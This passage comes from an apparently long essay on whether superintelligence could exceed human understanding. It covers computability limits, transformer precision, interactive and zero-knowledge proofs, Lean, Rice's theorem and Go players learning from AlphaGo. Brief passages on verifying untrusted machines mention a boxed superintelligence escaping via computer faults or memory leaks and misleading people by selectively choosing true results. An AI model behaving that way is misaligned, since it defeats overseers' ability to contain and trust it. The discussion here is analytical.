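There may also be nowhere to keep those digits. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on the information that a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E*, it is

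2π*RE* ÷ (ħ*c* ln 2) bits,

where *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere with a volume of one litre, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. If a superintelligence devoted all of them to a halting table, with one bit per program, the table would end at programs of about 140 bits, or some 17 characters of text. Most arrangements of matter would hold far less. Lloyd's own estimate for a kilogram in a litre was about 10³¹ bits.

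Bekenstein's reasoning depends on the physics of black holes, and nobody has tested the bound directly. If the bound is right, any mind that occupies a limited space has a finite number of possible states. Lloyd's figure allows about 2 to the power of 10³¹ states. Such a mind could still be enormously faster than a person, but that would be a practical gap.

### The precision of existing AI systems

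Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that store each number in a fixed and fairly small number of bits. Mathematicians have worked out in detail what transformers can compute at different levels of precision. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that researchers widely regard arbitrary real precision as unrealistic.

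A transformer that has to answer at once uses the same number of layers however long its input is. If it also uses a fixed number of bits for each value, it can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates. Such circuits cannot even determine whether most of the digits in a long string are 1s. Transformers can do this if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, from about 10 bits for a thousand symbols to 20 for a million. They can then still solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which most researchers believe is much weaker than P.

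Transformers can compute much more when they write out intermediate steps, which AI researchers call chain of thought. One idealised type of transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps may grow polynomially. With no limit on steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine. In 2026 Jiang and colleagues proved that logarithmic precision is enough for this, even with the kind of attention that real models use. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier symbol gets. In the simulation, the written steps replace the machine's tape. The transformer adds up the machine's past moves to locate its head, then finds the last time the head was there and reads the symbol that the machine left.

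Some earlier proofs instead stored the Turing machine's tape in high-precision numbers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that one proof from 2020 encoded the machine's whole memory in the digits of the network's internal values, so the number of bits had to grow with the amount of memory the machine used. That is much less than infinite precision, but no real network works like this.

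Recent results appear to disagree about how little precision is enough. Li and Wang showed in 2025 that a transformer of constant size can be as powerful as a Turing machine under suitable assumptions. But Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single fixed transformer of a common design cannot be that powerful if it has limited precision and must handle inputs of every length. Their proof covers tasks as simple as adding 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1, where each number of 1s has a different sum. The transformer's position codes eventually repeat, and the weight it gives to some symbols becomes small enough to round to zero, so beyond some length it can no longer tell all the sums apart.

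Infinite precision would not rescue this design if the transformer had to prefer its chosen answer by some fixed margin. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing any one symbol except the last, in an input of *n* symbols, changes the transformer's numerical output by at most

*C*(ln *n*)^(*L* − 1) ÷ *n*,

where *L* is the number of layers and *C* depends on the transformer. With three layers, this bound is 250 times smaller for a million symbols than for a thousand. Yet one changed digit can change the answer to a sum, however long the sum is.

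Qiao and colleagues also prove that transformers regain the power of a Turing machine when they have an external memory and some simple tools, as AI agents do. Existing AI systems, like people, therefore need something to write on to be computationally universal, and none of these results shows that they can exceed a Turing machine.

### Wiedermann's limit on superintelligence

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued that minds may be more powerful than Turing machines, but that superintelligence is still out of reach. He models a mind as a machine that receives an endless stream of inputs, remembers what it has learned and changes over time in ways that a program may be unable to describe. In one version the machine also receives "advice", a finite string that depends only on how many symbols the machine has read.

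Useful advice for the halting problem can be very short. For programs of *n* bits, it could be the program that runs longest before stopping. The machine would run that program to the end, and any other program of *n* bits still running by then would run forever. A machine that received the right advice for every *n* would solve the halting problem, so Wiedermann concludes that minds can have more than Turing power.

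He then proposes that human-level intelligence lies no higher than Σ₂. In support, he cites a suggestion by the physicist Roger Penrose that people might be able to decide statements of that form. He also cites a machine he designed with Jan van Leeuwen, which shows a red light for "no" or a green light for "yes" and can switch between them. Its answer is the colour it settles on. To decide whether a program stops, the machine runs the program with the red light on and switches to green if the program stops.

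This machine always ends up showing the right colour, but someone watching a red light can never be sure that it will stay red. The machine is an ordinary Turing machine, and a person with paper and two coloured lamps could follow the same procedure. Its extra power comes from a looser rule about what counts as giving an answer. So the fact that such machines reach Σ₂ is no evidence that human minds can do anything a Turing machine cannot.

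Wiedermann uses the busy beaver problem to argue that no superintelligence will solve problems that human minds could not solve in principle, however much computing power grows. The problem is to find the largest number of steps a Turing machine with *k* states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape and uses only two symbols. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that the answer for five states is 47,176,870. For six states, Wiedermann gives a minimum of 10²⁸⁷⁹, and researchers have since found machines that run for far longer. As *k* increases, these numbers grow faster than any function a program can compute, so even exponential growth in computing power would not keep up.

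That conclusion depends on an unusual definition. A superintelligence in Good's sense might surpass people by solving the same problems much faster and with fewer mistakes, which Wiedermann expects future machines to do. His argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible, and it supports the idea that the gap between such a machine and us would be practical.

His claim that minds exceed Turing machines is harder to accept. The right advice exists only in the sense that the number *r* exists, and he concedes that his proof does not show how a mind could obtain it. By his definitions, a series of ever larger printed tables could count as a mind with more than Turing power, provided the correct table arrived each time. His advice would also be useless in practice, because the mind would have to wait for the longest-running program to stop. He offers Σ₂ as a ceiling,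 so people could be far below it, and he presents it as a thesis, not a theorem.

### Wolpert's case for human limits

The physicist David Wolpert draws a much gloomier conclusion about human minds from the same hierarchies. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) begins with evolution. High intelligence is very rare among species, although other complicated abilities, such as vision and resistance to disease, are common. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the disadvantages of intelligence usually outweigh its benefits to an animal. Like Pinker, he expects evolution to have left us with limits. If a complete science requires some ability that was useless to our ancestors and did not arise as a side effect of a useful one, we probably lack it.

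He adds a statistical argument. Every other species that has ever lived lacked some ability needed to understand reality fully, since none could follow even our own science. Laplace's rule of succession is a rough formula for such cases. If all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the probability that the next will have it is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

For a billion species this is about 0.999999999, so we almost certainly have such a deficiency too.

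The rule gives this result only because it treats humans as a random draw from the list. By the same calculation, humans almost certainly cannot write, since no other species can. We know that we are unusual in exactly the abilities that matter here, though this doesn't show that our abilities are complete. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude.

Wolpert also points out that the range of mental abilities across all species has grown over time, apart from mass extinctions, and that some of the largest changes came when individuals combined into larger units, as cells did in animals. If the trend continues, future organisms will have abilities that no present species has. This is plausible and makes superior minds likely, but it does not show that we could not understand them. Wolpert suspects that our tools and culture have enlarged the abilities we began with but added no new kinds. This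 distinction is hard to apply, because anyone can describe a new ability, such as algebra, as an enlargement of an old one.

### What the hierarchies imply

Wolpert next imagines that we live in a computer simulation run by aliens, who might themselves be simulated by others, and asks whether each level must be weaker than the one above. One of his models uses Gödel's theorems. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some true statements can't be proved from it. Adding one of these statements as an axiom produces a stronger system, which leaves other true statements unproved, and so on forever. In his view, however we extend our minds, we would be weaker than aliens who reasoned in a system further up this sequence.

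But an axiom is a finite string of symbols. If the aliens told us theirs, we could write it down, reason from it and check their proofs. We might have no reason to trust it, since no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, but the aliens would have the same problem with their whole system.

In his other model, which uses oracles, Wolpert writes that however strong our own oracle might be, minds higher in the sequence would be less limited than ours. This follows from the mathematics only if such minds exist. It is a theorem that halting problems form a hierarchy, but this doesn't imply that anything in the universe occupies a level above the first, just as geometry doesn't imply that physical objects with a million dimensions exist. Simulation doesn't require a stronger machine, since one universal machine can simulate another.

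Wolpert also describes oracles that only make slow problems quick to solve. The mathematics of these oracles is less settled than he suggests, since the best-known hierarchy of this kind would collapse into a single level if P equals NP.

### Finite strings of symbols

Every mathematical statement we write is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite list of such statements. Human language has the same form. Some writers think it lucky that language suits mathematics so well and that mathematics suits the world, but Wolpert thinks the match may show only that we cannot conceive of anything else. An ant that could describe the world only by scent trails might be equally impressed by how well they described it.

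Wolpert asks what mathematics would be like without this restriction. A proof might have infinitely many lines. It might even have a line for every real number, with infinitely many symbols in each line, so that it resembled a curve more than a list. Mathematicians already study some such infinite structures, but they define and reason about them in finite strings. Wolpert thinks we can refer to such extensions of mathematics but not comprehend them.

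The finite strings have a more ordinary explanation. Symbols have to be distinct enough for people to copy them without mistakes, and a page has room for only so many. The same would be true of any mind that stored its thoughts reliably in a limited space. If the Bekenstein bound is right, a finite string can specify which of its distinguishable states such a mind is in, whether the mind is human, alien or machine. Finite strings would then be a consequence of physics, not a peculiarity of human conversation. Wolpert could answer that physicists derived the bound with finite strings, so it might share their limits.

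That answer exposes Wolpert to the charge of refuting himself, because his essay is also a finite string of symbols. If such arguments may miss most of reality, they may miss something that would overturn his own. He accepts this and compares it with Gödel's theorems. Mathematicians cannot prove that their axioms are free of contradictions, but they still trust the theorems they derive. Quantum mechanics likewise gives a tiny probability that a lion will appear beside someone on a sofa, but physicists do not act on that possibility. The mere possibility that an unknown fact would defeat an argument is not a reason to reject it.

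This is a good defence against the charge of incoherence, but Wolpert's opponents can use it too. If a mere possibility is no reason to doubt his argument, then the possibility that reality exceeds all finite descriptions is no reason to doubt physics. Wolpert needs positive evidence for his suspicion, so he has to rely on the evolutionary and statistical arguments, which are weaker than the defence.

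### Whether more computing power means more understanding

Even if a superintelligence did have a halting oracle, we would understand a good deal about its powers, though we could not reproduce them. We can define the oracle in a sentence. We know that it would settle Goldbach's conjecture, and that it could not solve the halting problem for machines that use it. Wolpert similarly excludes Gödel's theorems and the hierarchies of oracles from the things we cannot conceive, because he can describe these limits.

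We could also follow the superintelligence's reasoning afterwards. In any finite time, it would ask the oracle a finite number of questions. Given its program and a list of the answers, a person could carry out every step. The list would replace the oracle only for that piece of reasoning.

Something similar holds for infinite precision. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that the first *T* steps of one of their networks depend only on a number of digits proportional to *T*. A person with enough digits could therefore reproduce anything the network had done so far, but no finite list of digits would be enough for its whole future. If its weights had no finite description, as is true of most real numbers, no book could contain a complete theory of what it would do. This gap can't be crossed, but it concerns predicting everything the network will ever do, which nobody needs to do to understand a particular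 thought.

The oracle's answers might be harder to accept than the reasoning around them. For any set of axioms we trust, some programs run forever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. If the superintelligence reported that one of these programs never stops, it could not give us a proof we would accept. We would understand the claim but have no way of seeing why it was true. If the superintelligence relied only on the oracle, it would not see why either, because an oracle gives answers without explanations.

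A machine that checked every even number in a second would be in a slightly better position with Goldbach's conjecture, because it would have confirmed each case. We would fully understand what it had done, and we would be unable to do the same only until we had such a machine. If physics allowed a superintelligence to build a hypercomputer, people might be able to use one too. Wolpert lists this among the ways we might learn about things that are now inconceivable to us.

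He also thinks that ordinary computing will soon take AI systems beyond human understanding. Smart contracts are programs that carry out agreements automatically on a shared digital ledger, and they can perform any computation. Wolpert infers that humans will be unable, even in theory, to work out what happens when AI systems make such contracts with one another. But undecidability rules out only a general method, for the AI systems as well as for us, and people could still analyse or simulate many particular sets of contracts. The contracts might well be too fast and complicated for anyone to follow in practice, as he fears, but that would require no more than the power of a Turing machine.

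Wolpert is most concerned with a different kind of limit. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot understand the answers to our questions, but it also has no notion of what a question is. He asks whether our minds lack some equally basic notion. If they do, the lack need not have anything to do with computing power. Searle's rule book gave him no understanding of Chinese, and a halting oracle would not provide missing concepts either. A superintelligence could have the missing notion while running on an ordinary computer with finite memory and 16-bit numbers.

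## Knowing that a result is right without following how it was reached

If a superintelligence used concepts we lack, we might never be able to follow its reasoning. We could still know some things about what it does, because people can often predict what a stronger mind will achieve, or confirm that its answer is right, without knowing how it got there.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

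The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge once wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

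Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict a more intelligent agent's exact moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents similar reasoning as a proof. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

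This proves less than it appears to. One reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could predict each of Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program on paper, though only long after the game was over. Someone with a second copy of the computer could predict them in time without getting any better at chess. The principle therefore limits what people can foresee with their own minds. It also fails for games as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an unpredictable mind isn't necessarily superior, since an AI might surprise us by searching strategies that people find hard to think about, even if it is less competent overall.

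People who can't predict a chess player's moves may still predict the result. A player with an 800-point advantage on the Elo scale can expect to score about 99 per cent of the available points. But a spectator who guesses at random among 30 legal moves each turn has only about a 1 in 10⁵⁹ chance of predicting 40 of that player's moves in a row. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets stronger, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

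Arbital compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities that a spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet they expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. This is because they know that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, which the probabilities for single moves don't capture. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the spectator suspects that they have missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

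### What a forecaster needs to know

A visitor to a strange city who gets a lift to the airport from a local friend cannot predict the turns but can predict where the journey will end. Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses this example to identify what such a prediction requires. The visitor has to know three things:

- The friend wants them to catch their flight.
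- The friend is good enough at planning a route.
- The friend knows the city well enough.

The visitor doesn't need to know any of the roads, or even where in the city the journey starts.

Some readers of the LessWrong essay "Belief in Intelligence" doubted that it was remarkable to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom whatever path it takes. Another replied that someone who knew the chances of each bounce could work out where the ball would end up, whereas a spectator's probabilities for Kasparov's chess moves do not imply that he will win. A thermostat is a closer comparison. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. They can do this without knowing how a thermostat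 works, so a correct prediction of the outcome may reveal very little about what produced it.

For a superintelligence, the goal might be the hardest of the three things to establish. We know that Kasparov is trying to win at chess, and his record shows how good he is at it. But Yampolskiy notes that we may know an AI's goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better. Even a precise goal can be reached in many ways, most of which have bad side effects. For example, the visitor can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether the friend will drive through a red light on the way.

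We could predict some things without knowing the goal. In an example from Arbital, if we found superconducting cables in an alien machine, we could guess that they carried power efficiently, whatever the power was for. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that the laws of physics let us rule out some futures. Even a superintelligence presumably couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Yampolskiy also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible processes become predictable if one ignores the small-scale details.

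A machine that designed a smarter successor would have the same problem we do, since it could not predict its successor's actions in detail either. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's work on how the machine could still reason reliably about its successor. For example, it might prove that the successor will only take actions that the successor has first proved safe. The machine would then know that every action met this condition without knowing what the actions would be. Fallenstein and Soares think real systems are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs.

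### Checking an answer that is hard to find

Predicting that a stronger mind will succeed requires trusting its abilities, but checking its answer does not. Suppose a machine has to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person dividing by each prime in turn would succeed on the 23rd, 83. If the machine answers "83 and 97", the person can confirm this with one multiplication.

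The difference between checking factors and finding them is far greater for large numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit numbers by hand takes 300 × 300 = 90,000 single-digit multiplications and about as many additions, or some 50 hours at one operation a second. Finding the factors of the 600-digit product by trying every possible divisor could take around 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Much faster methods exist, but nobody has published one that would let an ordinary computer factor such numbers in a reasonable time. If a machine did find the two factors, a person could multiply them and know that they were right without knowing anything about how the machine had found them. Many other problems in NP, such as jigsaw puzzles, also seem to have solutions that are much easier to check than to find.

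### Questioning a machine that nobody trusts

Some true answers do not come with anything so easy to check. One example involves graphs, which are sets of numbered dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if renumbering the dots of one can turn it into the other. A machine can prove this by showing the renumbering. To prove that two graphs differ in structure, it would have to show that every renumbering fails, and there are 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to renumber just 20 dots.

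In *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991), Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that a machine could convince a person by answering questions instead. Each round has three steps:

1. The person secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. They renumber its dots at random and show the machine the result.
3. The machine says which graph it came from.

Let graph A be a hexagon and graph B be two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, and two lines meet at every dot. In the first round the coin selects A, and the renumbered copy has the lines 1–4, 4–2, 2–6, 6–3, 3–5 and 5–1. The machine follows the lines from dot 1, passes through every other dot before returning to dot 1, and answers "A". In the second round the coin selects B, and the copy has the lines 1–5, 5–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–2. The path from dot 1 now returns there after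 three lines, so the machine answers "B". The person continues in the same way for 20 rounds.

If A and B had the same structure, every renumbered copy would be equally likely to have come from either, so the machine would have to guess, however intelligent it was. Its chance of fooling the person by guessing right every time would be 1 in 2 after one round, 1 in 1,024 after ten and less than one in a million after 20.

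Anyone can see the difference between a hexagon and two triangles, but the test works equally well for graphs with thousands of dots, as long as the machine can tell them apart. The colour-blind woman's test with the cards works for the same reason. Both tests depend on keeping the person's choices secret from the machine. A machine that could see the coin, or that detected a pattern in the supposedly random choices, could convince the person of something false.

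### How much questioning can establish

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. The machine must be able to convince the person of any true claim of the relevant type, and no machine, however powerful, may have more than a small chance of convincing them of a false one. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs in which the person does only a polynomial amount of work. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

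In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several colleagues, proved that IP equals PSPACE. This means that if a machine could answer a question using a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took billions of years, a powerful enough machine could convince a person of the answer in a reasonably short conversation. One such question is which player would win a board game if both played perfectly and the game had to end after a limited number of moves.

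The main idea is to turn the question into a long sum and test the sum at random points. Suppose that

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* + 2*xy*,

and the machine has to add up *g* over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The right total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, but the machine claims that it is 8. The person questions it as follows:

1. They ask for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 4*x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. The machine needs 8, so it answers 4*x* + 2.
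2. The person picks a random value, *x* = 10, for which the machine's formula gives 42. They ask for *g*(10, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true formula is 21*y* + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41. The machine needs 42, so it answers 20*y* + 11.
3. The person picks another random value, *y* = 7. The machine's formula gives 151, but the person calculates that *g*(10, 7) = 157, so the machine has lied.

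The machine would have escaped detection if the person had picked *y* = 1, because both formulas give 31 there. But two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the person picks at random from a million values, the machine has at most a one-in-a-million chance of escaping in each round. Adding up the four cases would have been quicker here, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ cases and only 100 rounds.

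Mathematicians can turn logical conditions into such formulas, for example by writing "and" as multiplication and "not *x*" as 1 − *x*. The sum then counts the sets of answers that satisfy the conditions. If the machine proves that the total is zero, the person knows that no set of answers works without seeing why each one fails.

Shamir's theorem assumes the machine has unlimited computing power. A real superintelligence could use such methods only for questions it could answer itself.

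A person who questions several machines can establish even more. Detectives interview suspects separately because it is hard to keep two false stories consistent. MIP* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a person can confirm by questioning machines that cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles. The behaviour of these particles can be correlated in ways that no plan made in advance could reproduce. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues proved that MIP* equals RE, the class of problems whose "yes" answers someone could confirm by running a program for long enough.

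RE includes the halting problem. If a program stopped after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, two machines could convince a person of this in a conversation whose length depended on the program's text, not its running time. We would then not have to trust a halting oracle to know that a program stops. There is no comparable method for programs that run forever. The theorem also allows the machines unlimited computing power and any number of entangled particles, and the person would have to be sure the machines were not communicating.

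### Conviction without explanation

An ordinary proof usually reveals more than the fact it proves. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the example of a graph with a tour that visits every dot once and returns to the start. Drawing the tour proves that it exists, but also reveals the route. The paper defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that conveys nothing except that the claim is correct.

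Suppose that a machine knows how to renumber graph A to get graph B, and wants to prove that they have the same structure without revealing how. Each round again has three steps:

1. The machine renumbers A at random and shows the person the result, C.
2. The person tosses a coin to decide whether to ask how C matches A or how it matches B.
3. The machine shows them that match.

If A and B differed, C could match only one of them. The machine would therefore fail at least half the time, and its chance of passing all 20 rounds would again be less than one in a million.

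If A and B do have the same structure, the person sees only random renumberings. They could have produced the same kind of record alone by tossing the coin first, renumbering whichever graph it selected and writing down the result as C. They therefore cannot have learned anything about the secret renumbering from the record. They are convinced only because the machine showed them C before the coin was tossed.

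Goldreich and colleagues also proved that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption is possible. One such problem is deciding whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most a given length. In principle, a machine could make mathematicians practically certain that the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof of fewer than 17 million lines without revealing anything about how the proof goes. A person can therefore have excellent reason to believe a theorem without any explanation of why it is true. A superintelligence could instead share the whole proof, and a reader could then at least look for the explanation in it.

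### What a proof checker does

To use a proof checker such as Lean, a person or machine writes the definitions, the statement to be proved and enough detail for Lean to construct every step of the proof. A relatively small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by a fixed set of rules.

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows how simple the steps can be. Lean builds whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 2 is S(S(0)). Addition has two rules:

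*a* + 0 = *a*

*a* + S(*b*) = S(*a* + *b*)

The second rule turns 2 + 2 into S(2 + 1) and then S(S(2 + 0)). The first rule turns this into S(S(2)), which is 4. The proof of a deep theorem uses more rules and far more steps, but the kernel checks them just as mechanically.

Readers don't have to trust the author, because the kernel rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it. They still have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it, but experts can inspect the kernel or write a second one for comparison. Readers also need to know which axioms a proof relies on, because Lean lets authors add their own, and someone who adds a contradictory axiom can prove anything.

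### What checking leaves out

All these methods start from a question that somebody has stated, so they cannot help with the questions that Wolpert fears we cannot conceive. The formal statement must also match what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. If someone wrote "*n* − 5 = 0" to mean that *n* is 5, the statement would also be true when *n* is 3. Lean's kernel could check a proof of that statement correctly, but the proof would not establish the claim the author intended.

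Stating precisely what we want from an AI system is much harder. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harming them, and how likely harm must be before a machine should avoid an action. A flawless proof that a machine will never harm anyone would be only as good as its definition of harm.

Proving that one output is correct also doesn't give us a model of the mind that produced it. If a machine correctly factors one number, we still don't know how it would respond to another request. It could mislead us without ever stating a false theorem, by choosing which true ones to show us.

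### Why there is no test for every program

To know how a machine would behave in general, someone would have to study its program, but no single method of doing this works for every program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved this for properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

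For example, suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program would print the word "attack" for at least one input. Given any program *p* and input *x*, someone could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs *p* on *x* without printing anything, and prints "attack" if *p* stops. The new program prints the word exactly when *p* stops on *x*. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

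In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used such reasoning to argue that nobody could decide whether an arbitrary AI would harm people. Fox objects that Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that depend on how a program works. The number of states in a Turing machine is such a property, and anyone can count them. He thinks that intelligence and safety also depend partly on how a program works. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent. A program that gives a harmless answer could still leak a secret by writing it in memory and then erasing it, because anyone watching the memory would learn it. Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle these cases, but he also proves that some properties of this kind are undecidable, and he suspects that whether a machine is safely contained is one of them.

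Rice's theorem also allows people to analyse particular programs, and engineers can choose which programs to build. They could put a superintelligence inside a short outer program that gives it a number to factor and releases its answer only if the answer is two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is that number. Anyone could prove from the few lines of the outer program that it would never release a wrong answer, whatever the superintelligence was thinking. The proof would not cover anything the superintelligence did by other means, such as exploiting a fault in the computer.

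## What people have managed to learn from stronger minds

People can confirm that an answer is right without learning anything from the mind that found it. Whether they can also learn how a stronger mind thinks is partly an empirical question, and there is some evidence from workplaces, board games and mathematics. None of it involves a superintelligence, so it is only an analogy.

### Leaders who are cleverer than their followers

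In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published a theory of how people's intelligence affects their influence over a group. According to his own summary in *Abstracts 1-199*, he expected influence to peak somewhat above the group's average and then fall, partly because followers may not understand someone far cleverer than they are. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains that, under the theory, leaders can get through to people up to about one standard deviation below them, or 16 points on the IQ scale the theory uses. A leader with an IQ of 108 can then get through to people between 92 and 108, who make up about 38 per cent of the population. For a leader with an IQ of 148, the range is 132 to 148, which contains only about 2 per cent.

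People who are cleverer than the leader cause a different problem, because they can criticise what the leader says. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of people who score below *z* standard deviations above the average. The leader's influence is then

[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)],

where the first bracket is the share who can follow the leader and the second is the share who can criticise. This is largest when *z* = ½ + ln 2 ≈ 1.19, which is an IQ of about 119. In a group with a higher average, the best IQ for a leader is higher too.

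Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. The managers took an intelligence test, and their subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated their leadership. Clerical staff average about 106 on this test, and the theory put the best gap between leaders and followers at 18 points, so managers with an IQ of about 124 should have been rated highest. Ratings peaked at about 120, which was not significantly different from the prediction. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the decline was clear above 128. The theory also predicted that the cleverest managers would be more likely than others to use harmful styles of leadership, such as leaving their staff to fend for themselves, but the magazine reports that they were not.

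The study is only weak evidence about understanding, because it measured how people rated their managers, not whether they understood them. Staff may have marked down clever managers for seeming aloof, which is one of the theory's explanations. A leader can also be hard to follow without being less useful. Antonakis and colleagues mention research on American presidents in which the brightest won office by the narrowest margins, but brighter presidents performed better once elected.

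The theory also assumes that leaders do not simplify what they say. If they did, and everyone accepted the simpler version, comprehension would no longer limit their influence. A superintelligence that wanted people to understand it could presumably simplify a great deal.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Games are a better test than offices because researchers can measure the quality of each decision. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

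The following year a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. He concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. A few months later that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used a superhuman program called KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move, and after the move KataGo preferred. They scored the human's decision as

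100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the human's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the human's gives 49 per cent, the human's decision scores 97. The average score changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when superhuman Go programs appeared.

Players also began to depart earlier from sequences that anyone had played before. Before the programs appeared, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. The remaining gap was less than 0.1 points, so players lost much less by experimenting.

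Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had only memorised the programs' moves. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and found that the rest had also improved. Play improved between moves 21 and 50 too, where players could hardly have memorised the best reply because 99 per cent of games are unlike any earlier game by move 21. Players also got better at answering opponents who departed from KataGo's preferred line.

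These results suggest that the professionals learned something general, but not necessarily the programs' reasons. A player might come to feel that a certain kind of move is good without knowing why. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, and they leave open whether the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence on that point. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

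*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a smaller effect in 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024. The programs disrupted the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. But Beheim focused on the first two moves, whereas Shin and colleagues looked for the point at which the whole sequence became new. Players may have gone back to the usual first moves and continued differently.

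Copying probably accounts for some of the change. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017, when such a program became available to the public. But the match had already been improving over three centuries of recorded games. This suggests that people had been moving slowly towards the program's way of playing without help, and that it was not wholly foreign to them.

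### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go records show that people improved but not which ideas they learned. A chess experiment came closer to identifying the ideas. It used AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which became far stronger than any human by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

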